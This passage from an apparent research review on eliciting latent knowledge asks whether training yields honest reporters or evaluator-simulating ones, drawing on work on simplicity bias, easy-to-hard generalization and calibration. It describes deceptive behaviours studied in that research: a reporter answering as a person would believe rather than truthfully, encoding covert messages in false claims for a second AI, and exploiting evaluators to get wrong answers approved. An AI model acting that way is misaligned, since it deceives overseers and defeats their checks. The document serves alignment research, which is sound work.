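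Small neural networks seem to make trade-offs of this kind. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, trained networks to classify handwritten digits as smaller or greater than five. In one set of experiments, the last column of pixels in each image held a watermark that predicted the label better than the digit's shape did. To use the watermarks, a network had to memorise a bank of arbitrary patterns. Networks trained on a moderate number of images relied mainly on the digit, while those trained on more images relied on the watermark instead. When the bank of patterns was larger, it took more images for networks to switch to the watermark.

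In other experiments, the digit competed with a colour that was easier to use but less reliable. Across all configurations, the dataset size at which description length predicted a switch between features correlated at 0.976 with the size at which the networks switched. The change was gradual, though, and networks used both features near the switching point.

In the watermark experiments, the rule that uses the digit is like an honest reporter trained on data with predictable errors. It is simpler and still works when circumstances change, but it fits the labels slightly worse. Marty and colleagues conclude that limiting the training data can sometimes protect the robust rule. If the same holds for reporters, training on 10,000 labels could produce an honest reporter and training on a million could produce a dishonest one. Limiting the data helps only if the honest reporter is simpler to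 begin with, so the argument still depends on L(rule).

### Penalties that might favour honesty

A developer might try to make training favour the honest reporter by adding a penalty to the loss for a feature that seems likely to be greater in the simulator. For each such feature, Christiano and colleagues look for a counterexample, a possible world in which the penalty would favour the simulator instead.

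**Complexity.** In their pseudocode, this penalty is the sum of the squares of the reporter's weights. This may be a better measure of complexity than it looks, because *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that keeping weights small already very strongly favours functions that a short program can compute. The counterexample is a very large predictor, because the dictionary grows with the predictor while a model of a person has a fixed size. If the predictor works with atoms, or with the fields that make up atoms, the dictionary has to specify which arrangements of them count as a person in the room.

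In the Game of Life version, an honest program must store the exact pattern of cells that makes up each object people can name, so its length is proportional to the size of the pattern. The simulator needs only the rules by which people expect such objects to move and collide. The length of these rules grows more slowly, so the honest program is longer for large enough objects.

The developer could train a separate reporter for each question. An honest one would then need only a few dictionary entries, while a simulator would still need most of its model of a person. But even one entry can be arbitrarily long if the predictor is complex enough. Christiano and colleagues admit that the physics example can't be scaled up forever, because the physical world has finite complexity, but they add that translation may already be quite complex for existing deep learning models.

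**Computation time.** The predictor has already computed what happened, so an honest reporter can look the answer up, whereas a simulator must run through a person's whole chain of inference to answer even one question. But a predictor might have 10 trillion variables, and looking up almost anything might mean reading many of them. If a person's model of the world is small enough to compute with exactly, simulating the person takes the same amount of time however large the predictor is, so for a large enough predictor it will take less time than the lookup.

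Exact inference is impossible in general, since the world contains things like encrypted messages, so a simulator that always did its best could take any amount of time. But it only needs to do well on the training questions, and the predictor may not be able to decrypt a message either, in which case the honest reporter has no advantage. Christiano and colleagues still think a penalty on computation time is much more promising than one on complexity. They can't rule out that a cleverly built dataset would make honesty the quickest way to get every answer right, and they find the idea more plausible when it is combined with a penalty on answers that are inconsistent across inputs.

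A predictor works out events before it computes the video that shows them. An honest reporter can read the events, but a simulator has to read the video. Suppose a robber hides the theft behind a fake screen, which later rips in view of the camera. The honest reporter can answer as soon as the predictor has represented the theft. The simulator can't answer until the predictor has computed whether the screen rips, because a person who saw the rip would realise what happened. A developer could therefore favour the honest reporter by penalising reporters for all the computation that went into the variables they read.

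The counterexample is a more careful robber, who first rigs the camera so that it will always show the diamond and then decides whether to take it. Once the camera is rigged, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but the robber may still take it. A reporter could look for proof that the diamond is safe or that people will think so, and answer "yes" as soon as it finds either. This is sometimes faster than being honest. If it ever saves time on the training set, training may produce a reporter that uses this shortcut.

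**Working with many predictors.** An honest reporter translates the variables of one particular predictor. For example, it might test whether that predictor's 38th variable equals its 187th, which would be meaningless in a different predictor. A simulator reads only the actions and the video, so it works with any predictor that represents those in the same way. To discourage simulators, a developer could penalise a reporter based on the logarithm of the number of predictors it works with.

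But a simulator could check which predictor it is attached to, answer as a person would if it is the expected one, and output nonsense otherwise. It would then work with exactly one predictor and get the best possible score. Storing a description of the predictor makes the simulator more complex, but not by much if the predictor is simple to describe. For example, the Game of Life has only a few rules, but its grid can be as large as you like. In a world like that, the check adds little complexity or computation, while the dictionary is long and slow to use. A combination of penalties on complexity, computation time and the number of predictors could therefore still favour the simulator.

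In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, where Christiano and colleagues wrote their report, offered prizes for new proposals and received 197. Its *ELK prize results* groups most of the proposals by the counterexamples that defeat them. Several relied on the fact that a simulator gives the same answer for any two scenes with the same video, whereas an honest reporter can tell the scenes apart. A developer might therefore be able to reward reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state.

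A simulator can get this reward by using the predictor's state as a random seed, an arbitrary number that determines the result of a random choice. Suppose a person who saw the video would think there was a 90% chance that the diamond was safe and a 10% chance that somebody had swapped it. The simulator reads an arbitrary digit from the predictor's state and answers "swapped" if the digit is 7 and "safe" otherwise. Its answers vary from scene to scene, but they give no information about whether the diamond is there. On training scenes, where people are certain, it still gives the correct label every time.

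Other entrants proposed rewarding answers that help a second AI with some task, because random answers would be useless to it. The Alignment Research Center replied that a reporter could use its answers as a code. If nobody can check what is happening on the dark side of the Moon, the reporter can encode a message in false claims about it, and the second AI can learn to read them. That trick is easy to stop, but more natural questions can also leave the reporter free to answer in code.

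None of these counterexamples shows that a real model would be dishonest. Christiano and colleagues want a method that succeeds however the predictor works, so they reject a penalty if they can describe a plausible world where it fails, even an unlikely one. Most of their counterexamples need a predictor that is enormous compared with a person's model of the world. A penalty that fails this test could still be enough to favor honest reporting in an ordinary case. At the time, Christiano thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that the worst case could be solved.

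### Making honesty pay for itself

Earlier in 2021, Christiano had tried to change how the complexity is counted. A model with an honest reporter describes language twice, once in the dictionary of what words mean and again in its picture of people, which has to include how they use words. If training could infer one from the other, the dictionary would add no complexity.

The proposed model has two outputs, one that gives the honest answer and one that predicts what a person would say. Training chooses the weights in two stages. The first stage covers both outputs and part of the model's picture of the world, but not how people answer questions. The second chooses the remaining weights, considering only values that make the two outputs agree on the training set.

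Narrowing a choice reduces the number of bits needed to specify it. Picking one of 1,024 settings takes 10 bits, but if only 128 of them make the outputs agree, picking one of those takes 7. In Christiano's example, specifying half of the picture of the world and both outputs takes half a trillion bits plus 11,000. If only one in 2^10,000 possible models of people uses words as the dictionary defines them, the other half of the picture takes half a trillion bits minus 10,000. The total is a trillion plus 1,000 bits, the same as for the simulator alone.

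At best, then, the method restores the tie. Christiano suggested breaking it with a slower, more careful labelling process that would catch some of the simple process's mistakes. The honest output would then fit the data better than a simulation of the simple process.

*Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* examines the proposal as a contest in which an attacker looks for a dishonest model with a shorter description than the honest one. Hubinger found many such attacks. In one, the problem is that if specifying which weights belong to which of the two stages takes many bits, the savings in description length disappear. He had no satisfactory solution to this.

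A more general difficulty is that agreement between the outputs is only one of many conditions that a model could impose on its own weights. A dishonest model could instead require its picture of the world to be logically consistent, which rules out most settings of the weights and so saves many bits. The honest model could impose both conditions, but their savings may overlap. If consistency already fixes much of how people use language, adding the agreement condition saves fewer than 10,000 further bits, which is not enough to offset the extra bits that honesty requires.

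The training data makes this worse. Suppose a model can predict the second half of each training video from the first. A dishonest model could require its picture of the world to make those predictions correctly, and that condition might determine almost everything, including natural language. Hubinger thought this was probably the most damaging attack on the original version, and tried to block it by requiring the two outputs to agree on all possible inputs instead of only the training set.

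The change caused new problems. People get some questions wrong, so the outputs should have to agree only on questions that the person ought to understand. "Ought to" is hard to define. If it means only that the person answers correctly, the condition is always satisfied. A model could also make the condition easier to meet by changing how it represents people. For instance, it could represent people as never choosing to live for a million years, so it would not have to represent what they would say if they did.

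In the extreme case, the people in the model understand nothing. The outputs then never have to agree, so the condition rules nothing out. Such a model could not fit the training data, but it shows that the condition can be satisfied without saving the bits that were supposed to offset the length of the dictionary. Hubinger calls this the "rocks for brains" problem and considers it basically fatal to the revised version. The attempt to guarantee that the simulator would have no advantage therefore failed, but neither he nor Christiano had shown that the simulator is simpler.

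### What networks favour when several rules fit

All of this assumes that training favours simple rules, and there is good evidence that it often does. Many settings of a network's weights compute the same function, and some functions are far more common than others. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) summarises 2019 work by Valle-Pérez and colleagues, who found evidence that the probability of a function falls exponentially as its complexity increases. According to *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), one of the measures used for such results was Lempel–Ziv complexity, which is based on how much a compression program can shorten the list of the function's outputs.

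If each extra bit of complexity halved a reporter's probability, then of two reporters that fit the training data perfectly, one that was 20 bits simpler would be about a million times as likely. A bias this strong would decide which of the two is learned, but we can't tell which one it would favour without knowing which is simpler.

In 2019, Rahaman and colleagues found a related effect, known as spectral bias, in which a network fits the slowly varying parts of the target function before the rapidly varying ones. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) treats this as separate from simplicity bias because it concerns the order in which a network learns, not which functions its weights tend to represent. The paper also points out that the strength and usefulness of the simplicity bias can both vary. The choice of activation function (the simple operation each unit applies to its input)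 can change the bias. The bias helps networks avoid overfitting but also leads them to rely on shortcuts.

Which rule is simpler to learn can depend on the network's design. *What they do when in doubt* (2020) tested three kinds of network on training examples that fitted more than one rule, as the examples for a reporter do even when every label is correct. It used description length to measure each network's bias toward one rule or another. The biases differed greatly, and transformers, the design behind today's language models, were biased toward rules based on hierarchical structure.

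Newer work finds a simplicity bias in transformers too. *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) reports that transformers typically learn patterns that involve a few inputs before those that involve many, and that nobody has fully explained this bias. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) notes that a language model can often predict the same text from a memorised phrase, a grammatical template or the general topic, and argues that training favours whichever is easiest.

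A preference for simple rules also doesn't guarantee that those rules are right. According to *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026), classical learning theory proves that simplicity leads to good generalisation when simplicity is defined for a whole class of models. Recent explanations of deep learning define it for individual models instead, and have no such proof. Anyone who expects training to produce an honest reporter therefore needs evidence that the honest reporter is the simple one, and the general success of neural networks doesn't provide it.

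### Why pretraining changes the question

Most of these measurements start from random weights. A developer would more likely build a reporter from a language model that has already gone through pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict text. The relevant measure is then how far each reporter is from the pretrained weights, which can be very different from its complexity when starting from random weights.

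Suppose pretraining leaves a model with eight ready-made ways of answering questions, all equally easy to elicit. Selecting one takes only three bits, even if specifying the same behaviour from scratch would take a million. Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining can make a complex but robust rule easier to learn in this way. It could also make an evaluator simulator easier to learn, since much of the text that language models learn to predict consists of people saying what they think.

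*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren et al., 2026) gives a way to measure such distances. In its setup, Alice and Bob have identical copies of a pretrained model, and Alice sends Bob the labels of a dataset one at a time. Alice encodes each label using the model's current predictions, Bob decodes it using the same predictions, and both then train their copies on it. Labels that the model predicts well take few bits to send. The measure is the total number of bits sent minus the number that the same quantity of new labels would take with the final model. This difference is the predictive information that the model absorbed from the data.

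The measure should help distinguish fine-tuning that brings out an ability the model already has from fine-tuning that teaches it a new one. We would like to know whether honest reporting or simulating the evaluator is easier to bring out.

Other evidence also suggests that the starting point matters. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) argues that pretrained networks can have an entirely different set of inductive biases from networks trained from scratch. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) studied models that behave badly on a wide range of questions after fine-tuning on a narrow set of examples. The models' internal activations on the test questions before fine-tuning could predict how well they would behave on those questions afterwards. Changing the training schedule did not produce a strong run that fitted the training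 data equally well but behaved better. So some of the behaviour that seems to be determined during fine-tuning may already be settled before it begins.

*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) gives some support to the view that honest reporting is simpler to learn. It examines experiments in which a language model must predict how another model will classify some text. When the classification was easy, explanations of the other model's behaviour made little difference, and the predictions seemed to depend mostly on what the predicting model itself would expect the answer to be. Telling it to simulate the other model did not improve its predictions. Answering the question was apparently easier than simulating another model's answer, though explanations mattered more when the classification was hard. The experiments also involved prompting, not training, and the target was another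 classifier. Simulating people may be easier, because a language model has seen far more of how people answer questions.

As of November 2026, nobody can determine a model's inductive biases from its design alone. *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases* (2026) leaves characterising them to future research, and says that choosing a training method for a given dataset is largely trial and error. Even the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the weights, can change the kind of solution a network learns.

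A developer could still estimate how much a model has to learn to report honestly, and how much to report what the evaluator believes. They could collect questions that the evaluator is known to get wrong, train one copy of the model on the correct answers and another on the evaluator's answers, and compare how much information each copy has to absorb. If the correct answers required much less, that would be real evidence that honest reporting is simpler to learn, at least for that model and evaluator. But the comparison would cover only mistakes that somebody had already found, and honest reporting might require much more information on questions that nobody can check.

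## Does training on correctly checked answers carry over to harder or different questions?

Arguments about simplicity don't settle how a real model will answer, but developers can partly find out by experiment. They can train a model on some checkable questions, then check whether its answers to the others are true. In July 2021, Christiano described a careful version of this experiment in *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes*.

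### A grid with one empty cell

The example is a language model that has learned to predict English and French text without a large set of translations. People want to ask it, in English, about French sentences. They can look up grammar in a textbook and definitions in a dictionary, but they cannot judge tone. So they fine-tune the model on questions about grammar and definitions, then ask it about tone.

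| | Grammar | Definitions | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the knowledge to predict text | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gives plausible answers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gives accurate answers | Yes | Yes | ? |

The top row makes this test different from most tests of generalization. A model that predicts French text well has to use tone, because an angry letter continues differently from a sad one. If the model answers questions about tone badly, it has the knowledge but does not report it. In most tests, a wrong answer could just as well mean that the model never had the knowledge.

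Bilingual speakers can grade the answers about tone in the experiment, but not in the situation it imitates. Because some kinds of question are harder than others, Christiano suggests comparing the model's answers on tone with those of a second model that was trained on tone, rather than with its own answers on grammar.

The columns could also be languages, with training on German and Spanish and testing on French, or reading levels, with training up to eighth grade and testing on college texts. Christiano wants only three to five columns, although models usually generalize better from many varied categories. He thinks developers will face only a few kinds of question that matter: those people can answer quickly, those that need careful thought, those where only a very thorough analysis catches the mistakes, and those people never get right. Developers have to fill the last column by extrapolating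 from the other three.

Christiano guessed that training on grammar and definitions alone would not be enough, so he added the middle row. Someone who can't judge tone still knows what an answer about tone looks like. If they ask whether a writer is angry or sad and the model replies that "en colère" means "angry", they can tell that it has not answered the question. A reply that a certain word suggests sadness is the right kind of answer, even if it is wrong. People can therefore reward plausible answers about tone while rewarding only correct ones about grammar and definitions. They could also penalise answers that clash with the literal meaning of the sentence, or that change when the same expression appears in another context.

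Rewarding a model for plausible answers may only teach it to produce plausible falsehoods. Such a reward favours a model that simulates its evaluators, and if honesty doesn't carry over without this training, adding it could hide the failure instead of fixing it. A model anywhere between fully honest and coherent but often wrong might also pass the checks. But each extra check rules out some ways of being wrong, and the model also has to be right about grammar and definitions, so telling the truth everywhere might become the easiest rule to learn. Christiano put the chance of a strong positive result at about 50%. He did not expect models of that time to fail by simulating their evaluators, and thought that more mundane failures would appear first.

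### From easy questions to hard ones

Most of the experiments that fit this design train a model on easy questions with correct labels and test it on hard ones. An early example, *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024), mainly used Llama-2-70B, an open model from Meta, and repeated some tests on other models with between 7 and 72 billion parameters. The questions covered school science, high-school and college science and mathematics, trivia that requires combining several facts, and mathematical word problems.

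They defined "easy" in seven ways. Six reflected difficulty for people: school grade, an expert's rating, the type of thinking required, the length of the question, the length of the answer, and the number of reasoning steps. The seventh measured how hard weaker models found the question. To express how well easy training worked, they calculated

gap recovered = (E − U) / (H − U).

All three letters stand for accuracy on hard questions: E after training on easy questions, H after training on hard ones, and U with no training examples. If U is 50%, H is 60% and E is 58%, training on easy questions recovers 80% of the gap between U and H.

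Llama-2-70B usually recovered between 70% and 100% with only eight or ten worked examples in its prompt. Fine-tuning on 160 questions gave similar results, except on the word problems, where training on easy questions worked less well. Recovery was lower when the jump in difficulty was larger. On college science questions, recovery was 74% with examples from eighth-grade science and 57% with examples from third grade.

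Ten third-grade examples can't teach a model college chemistry. Hase and colleagues conclude that easy examples bring out knowledge the model already has, in a way that depends little on how hard the question is, which is the pattern one would hope for from an honest reporter. They also tried trivially simple examples in the same format, and accuracy varied with the difficulty of the examples, so learning the format doesn't explain the whole effect. However, easy training can recover a large share of the gain from hard training simply because that gain is small. If training on hard questions raises accuracy by only two points, easy training that adds one point has recovered half the gain.

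Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, used competition mathematics problems with official difficulty levels from 1 to 5, and counted levels 1 to 3 as easy. They fine-tuned two versions of Llemma, a language model for mathematics. On a test covering all five levels, the version with 34 billion parameters solved 20.6% of the problems when given only worked examples in its prompt, 32.2% after training on easy problems, and 35.4% after training on every level. Training on easy problems therefore produced about 78% of the improvement that training on every level did. Sun and colleagues avoid such ratios because models trained only on easy problems sometimes do better than models trained on all of them.

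That happened with the smaller version, which has 7 billion parameters. It solved 14.9% of the hard problems after training on easy ones and 13.7% after training on every level. Training on easy problems did no worse here, but both models failed on about six in seven hard problems, so the result is weak evidence about hard problems that a model is able to solve.

Sun and colleagues also used the easy problems to train graders, which are models that score solutions. They found that grading carried over to hard problems better than answering did. In a programming experiment, a 34-billion-parameter model wrote 16 programs for each interview-level problem, and a grader trained on introductory problems picked the program it scored highest. This raised the share of problems solved from 3.3% with a single program to 10.7%. A developer who can't label hard questions might therefore train a grader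 on easy ones and use its scores as the reward when training on hard ones.

Using such a grader as the reward raised the smaller Llemma model's score on the whole mathematics test from 28.8% to 34.0%, slightly above the 33.0% that an earlier model had reached after training on problems of all difficulty levels. But most of the improvement was on easy problems, where accuracy rose from 44.1% to 53.8%. On hard problems it rose from 14.9% to 16.0%, or about three more problems out of roughly 260.

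Results were worse in chess. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) trained models on correctly labelled puzzles with difficulty ratings of at most 1,200, or 900 in another version. The models got better at easy puzzles but underperformed on puzzles rated above 2,000. The paper cautions that puzzles that are easy for people can be hard for models, and vice versa.

### Easy for whom?

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, took up that problem by measuring difficulty for models alone. They collected the answers that thousands of language models had given to six benchmarks, including grade-school science, mathematics and logic puzzles. They then applied item response theory, a method that exam boards use to estimate the difficulty of questions and the ability of students at the same time. In the version they used,

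probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β)),

where θ is the model's ability and β is the question's difficulty. When the two are equal, the model has an even chance of being right. When θ is higher by 2, the chance is about 88%.

Kordi and colleagues sorted each benchmark into ten equal groups by difficulty, fine-tuned seven Qwen and Llama models of 1 to 14 billion parameters on one group at a time, and tested them on the other nine. Training usually helped most on groups of similar difficulty. After training on the easiest group of one broad knowledge benchmark, the largest model improved on neighbouring groups, but the benefit was gone by the middle of the range. When the gap in difficulty was large enough, accuracy sometimes fell below its level before fine-tuning. Grade-school science showed almost no transfer in either direction. Grade-school mathematics showed moderate transfer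 for the Qwen models but little for Llama. The study compared the fine-tuned models with the original models, not with models trained on the hard questions, so it doesn't show how much of the gap between them training on easier questions recovers.

The disagreement with Hase and colleagues comes partly from how difficulty is measured. Human measures of difficulty were mostly unrelated to difficulty for models. The strongest correlation was 0.56, between answer length and difficulty for models in competition mathematics, and on another benchmark longer answers went with easier questions. So a training set that people consider easy may contain many questions that are hard for models, which would make the difference in difficulty between the training and test sets smaller than it looks.

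Difficulty for people is the more relevant measure for a developer who wants honest answers to questions that people can't check, because it determines which questions get labels. Models often don't know the answers to questions that are hard for them, and then even an honest reporter would get them wrong. Those questions lack the "yes" in the top row of Christiano's grid. It is more worrying that accuracy sometimes fell below its starting point, because the model had been able to give better answers before training. But this drop may not be a failure of honesty. Kordi and colleagues fine-tuned all of a model's weights for five passes through each group, and on the smallest benchmark a group has only about 76 questions. Training that hard on so few examples can damage a model in other ways.

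Later work also supports training on a range of difficulties. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) trained models using a teacher model's feedback on their answers. Models trained only on grade-school problems, or only on extremely hard ones, generally did worse than models trained on a mixture.

A problem can also be hard to solve but easy to check. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) sorts its training problems by how easy they are to check. When a language model graded the answers, training on hard-to-check problems led to a score of 43.41 on later tests, compared with 41.18 for easy-to-check problems. When a fixed set of rules graded the answers, training on hard-to-check problems led to the lower score, 35.67 compared with 39.63, because the rules gave less accurate rewards on those problems. Restricting training to easily checked answers therefore lowered the score by only about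 two points when a language model did the grading, and was the better choice when the grading was unreliable.

The widest gap between training and test questions was in an experiment by Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), reported in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to tell true from false statements about which of two numbers is larger. They then used it to judge whether sequences of computer commands were safe or malicious. With Llama 3.1 70B, the probe gave a safe sequence a better score than a malicious one 87% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With the 8-billion-parameter version, the figure was only 67%. The 70B result suggests that the larger model represents something like truth in a similar way across very different subjects,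 although the same probes can go wrong when another feature is more prominent than truth. Because the result concerns what a probe can read from the model, it doesn't show how training would change what the model says.

### Does calibration carry over?

A model that can't be sure of an answer can still be honest about how sure it is. The usual reward for correct answers treats a lucky guess and a well-founded answer alike, so it gives the model no reason to state its confidence accurately. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state a confidence q along with its answer, and subtracted the Brier loss from the reward. If the answer is correct with probability p, the expected reward is

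p − [(p − q)² + p(1 − p)]

= p² − (p − q)².

The model maximizes its expected reward by stating a confidence of q = p, which gives an expected reward of p². This is largest for the answer most likely to be correct, so the model gains nothing by choosing a worse answer whose correctness it can predict more accurately. The logarithmic score would not guarantee this. If the model's best answer had an even chance of being right, stating its confidence honestly would give an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, but it could get 0 by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating zero confidence.

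Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs so that the model would sometimes have good reason to be unsure. In a separate run, they trained it on mathematics. They tested each trained model on the kind of question it had trained on and on several other kinds. Wang, Luo and colleagues later tested the same reward on a newer model, Qwen3-8B, in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026). They trained it on mathematics and tested it on eight other benchmarks.

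The table gives the calibration error, which is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that were correct. If a model's stated confidence is 90% and 60% of its answers are correct, its error is 0.30.

| Training questions | Test questions | Before training | Reward for correctness only | Reward with Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-paragraph questions (Damani and colleagues) | Same kind | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
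| | Six other datasets | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics (Damani and colleagues) | Same kind | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| | Five other datasets | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| Mathematics (Wang and colleagues) | Same kind | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.14 |
| | Eight other datasets | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.31 |

Calibration carries over only in part. The Brier reward removed 58% to 94% of the original error on the kind of question used in training, and about a third to a half on other kinds. In all three cases, the ordinary reward made calibration on other kinds of question worse than before training. Damani and colleagues say that the error outside the training domain is often still high in absolute terms. On unfamiliar questions, their model also sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that could not all be true.

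A model can reduce its calibration error without learning anything about individual questions. If it is right 56% of the time and always states 56% confidence, its error is zero. To test whether it can tell which of its answers are right, it is better to measure how often it gives a correct answer higher confidence than a wrong one. Training on multi-paragraph questions raised this rate from 54% to 68% on the six other datasets, while mathematics training raised it only from 53% to 60% on its five other datasets. So the model learned something that carries over to other datasets, but part of the improvement in calibration error probably came from a general reduction in confidence.

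Wang and colleagues offer an explanation for the remaining error that doesn't involve dishonesty. Before this kind of training, models almost always state high confidence. The three models the researchers examined gave a confidence below 0.5 for fewer than 5% of answers, even though many of the answers were wrong. Reinforcement learning can only reward what the model tries, and the push towards each confidence value is proportional to how often the model states it. Low values therefore get almost no training, even when they would score much better. After training, the model still stated only a few high values. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a harder mathematics benchmark than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

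The remedy is a stage of fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. The model tries each question 50 times, and the target confidence for an answer is the average of the share of attempts that succeeded and a score of 1 if this answer was correct or 0 if it was wrong. If 30 of the 50 attempts succeeded, a correct answer gets a target of 0.8 and a wrong one gets 0.3. The fine-tuning set contains equal numbers of examples at each confidence value. With this stage added, training with the Brier reward produced an error of 0.09 on mathematics and 0.18 on the other benchmarks, with no loss of accuracy.

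The other rewards they tried had mixed results. Across all five methods, errors on unfamiliar benchmarks ranged from 0.24 to 0.48 before the new stage and from 0.17 to 0.19 with it. C3RL was the worst of the five without the new stage, leaving the model slightly less well calibrated than it was before any training. *Scaling with Confidence* (2026), the paper that introduced C3RL, reports remarkable generalization to unfamiliar datasets, though with different models. It also reports that the Brier reward can reduce accuracy. Llama-3.2-3B was better calibrated when trained with the Brier reward than with the ordinary one, but it answered fewer questions correctly because it gave more wrong answers with deliberately low confidence.

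### Forecasters trained on real outcomes

Forecasting avoids one weakness of these tests, because nobody knows the answer when the model gives a probability. Several groups have trained forecasters on outcomes and found better calibration on new questions of the same type. In *Do Your Own Research* (2026), a model trained on about 2,100 questions learned to search for evidence and make forecasts. Its calibration error fell from 0.185 to 0.128, lower than that of every leading commercial model in the comparison. *FutureWorld* (2026) used the Brier loss to train a forecaster on real outcomes as they arrived over eight days. The forecaster's accuracy on a fixed set of 500 questions generally improved from day to day.

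Such gains may be weak evidence of improvement on other types of questions. In the experiment by Turtel and colleagues, the trained forecasters gave low probabilities much more often than the original model did. Part of their improvement may therefore have come from learning how rarely the events in this type of question happen, which would help little with other types.

*Future-as-Label* (2026) comes closer to testing transfer. It trained Qwen3-32B with the logarithmic score and tested it on 500 synthetic questions about future events and 293 questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting site. Performance on both sets improved during training. The final calibration error was 0.06 on the synthetic questions and 0.10 on the Metaculus ones, so the model was less well calibrated on questions from an outside source.

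*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) reports the widest transfer. Qwen3 models trained on open-ended forecasting questions built from daily news became better calibrated, and the improvement carried over to popular benchmarks unrelated to forecasting. This is the kind of result to look for in Christiano's grid, with training on outcomes in one column and improvement in another. But the benchmark answers are ordinary facts that someone has already checked.

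Even in forecasting, the model may have already seen the answer. Developers often train on events that have already happened, and Xu et al. (2026) warn in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* that resolved questions may appear in the pretraining data. Chandak and colleagues tried to prevent such leaks by retrieving news only from a fixed offline collection and testing on events between May and August 2025.

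### The help that pretraining gives

Pretraining creates a more general problem than leaked answers. The text a model learns to predict already contains something close to honest answers to questions about French, whereas convincing nonsense about French is much rarer. Christiano thought this was the biggest weakness of his translation example. Training on grammar and definitions might succeed because it triggers a habit the model picked up from textbooks and language forums. No such text exists for things no human knows, so the habit might not extend to them.

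The same concern applies to the results of Hase and colleagues. Science textbooks and exam websites contain many correct answers to college questions. Ten correct answers to third-grade questions may simply prompt the model to continue the text as if it were a reliable answer key. Hase and colleagues could not rule out that their models had memorised some of the test questions, and neither could Kordi and colleagues.

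Christiano suggested using a subject that the model has learned from practice, not from text. A developer could train one model both to play Go and to answer questions in English, and then train it to answer questions about the game, such as whether a group of stones is alive. Or they could use a model that plays the video game StarCraft and has no text about it in its training data. The model would have to learn to put its knowledge into words without human examples to copy. If honesty carried over from some kinds of question about the game to others, pretraining on similar text could not explain it.

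### Held-out questions are only stand-ins

A Go expert could still grade the answers in that experiment. Any experiment of this kind needs the correct answers to the held-out questions, because the experimenter can't measure the model's accuracy without them. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not extend to questions where almost no amount of human effort can produce a reliable label, such as unsolved scientific problems.

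Canavan and colleagues tested something closer to such questions by mixing mathematics problems with political opinions that have no correct answer. A good method would give confident scores to the mathematics and middling scores to the opinions. They measured how much of the variation in a method's scores came from the mathematics. An ideal method would get close to 100%, and one equally confident about both would get 50%. Every method that didn't use labels from the task itself stayed below 60%, including the probe trained on comparisons of numbers, although some of these methods classified the mathematics well. Canavan and colleagues warn that where nobody has labels, a failure like this may go unnoticed until it does serious damage.

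Christiano was less worried about stand-ins. He thought that enough experiments would show when honesty generalizes, and that developers could then ask whether questions beyond human ability differ in any important way. Experimenters could also choose harder stand-ins, such as technical vocabulary that most bilingual people don't know.

However, strong transfer does not distinguish an honest reporter from one that simulates a well-informed person, because such a person would know the answers to both the third-grade and the college questions. It is evidence only against a reporter that imitates someone with a third-grade education. Calibration training has the same problem, because the stated confidence only has to match the chance that the answer key will agree. Distinguishing the two reporters requires questions that the simulated person gets wrong and the model could get right.

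## Do models copy their evaluators' mistakes?

When labels contain errors, an honest reporter and an evaluator simulator no longer earn the same score. Friedl and colleagues proved that a model with the highest possible score must repeat any mistake it can learn to predict, but real training stops well short of that score. A model trained on flawed labels might therefore ignore the errors or copy them. If its answers can affect the evaluator's verdict, it might also learn to exploit the evaluator to get wrong answers approved.

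When a model makes the same mistake as its evaluator, that is evidence of an evaluator simulator only if the model had the information to answer correctly. Otherwise, both may be wrong about the same thing without the model copying the evaluator.

### A small model in the evaluator's place

OpenAI's *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* used a small language model as a stand-in for the human evaluator. The researchers fine-tuned it on correct labels and had it label new examples, some of which it got wrong. They then fine-tuned a much larger model, the student, on the small model's labels. For comparison, they trained a copy of the larger model on correct labels and called its accuracy the ceiling. Their measure is the performance gap recovered,

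PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor),

where each term is accuracy on test questions. A student that repeats every one of its supervisor's answers has a PGR of 0, and one that matches the ceiling has a PGR of 1.

In one experiment the supervisor was AlexNet, an old image classifier that labelled 56.6% of photographs correctly. The student was a simple classifier attached to DINO, a newer vision model. It reached 64.2% when trained on AlexNet's labels and 74.9% when trained on correct ones, so it recovered 7.6 of the 18.3 points between AlexNet's accuracy and its own best result, a PGR of about 0.42. DINO had learned from images without any labels, so the student can't have improved on AlexNet by recalling answers that people had written down, an explanation that is harder to rule out for language models.

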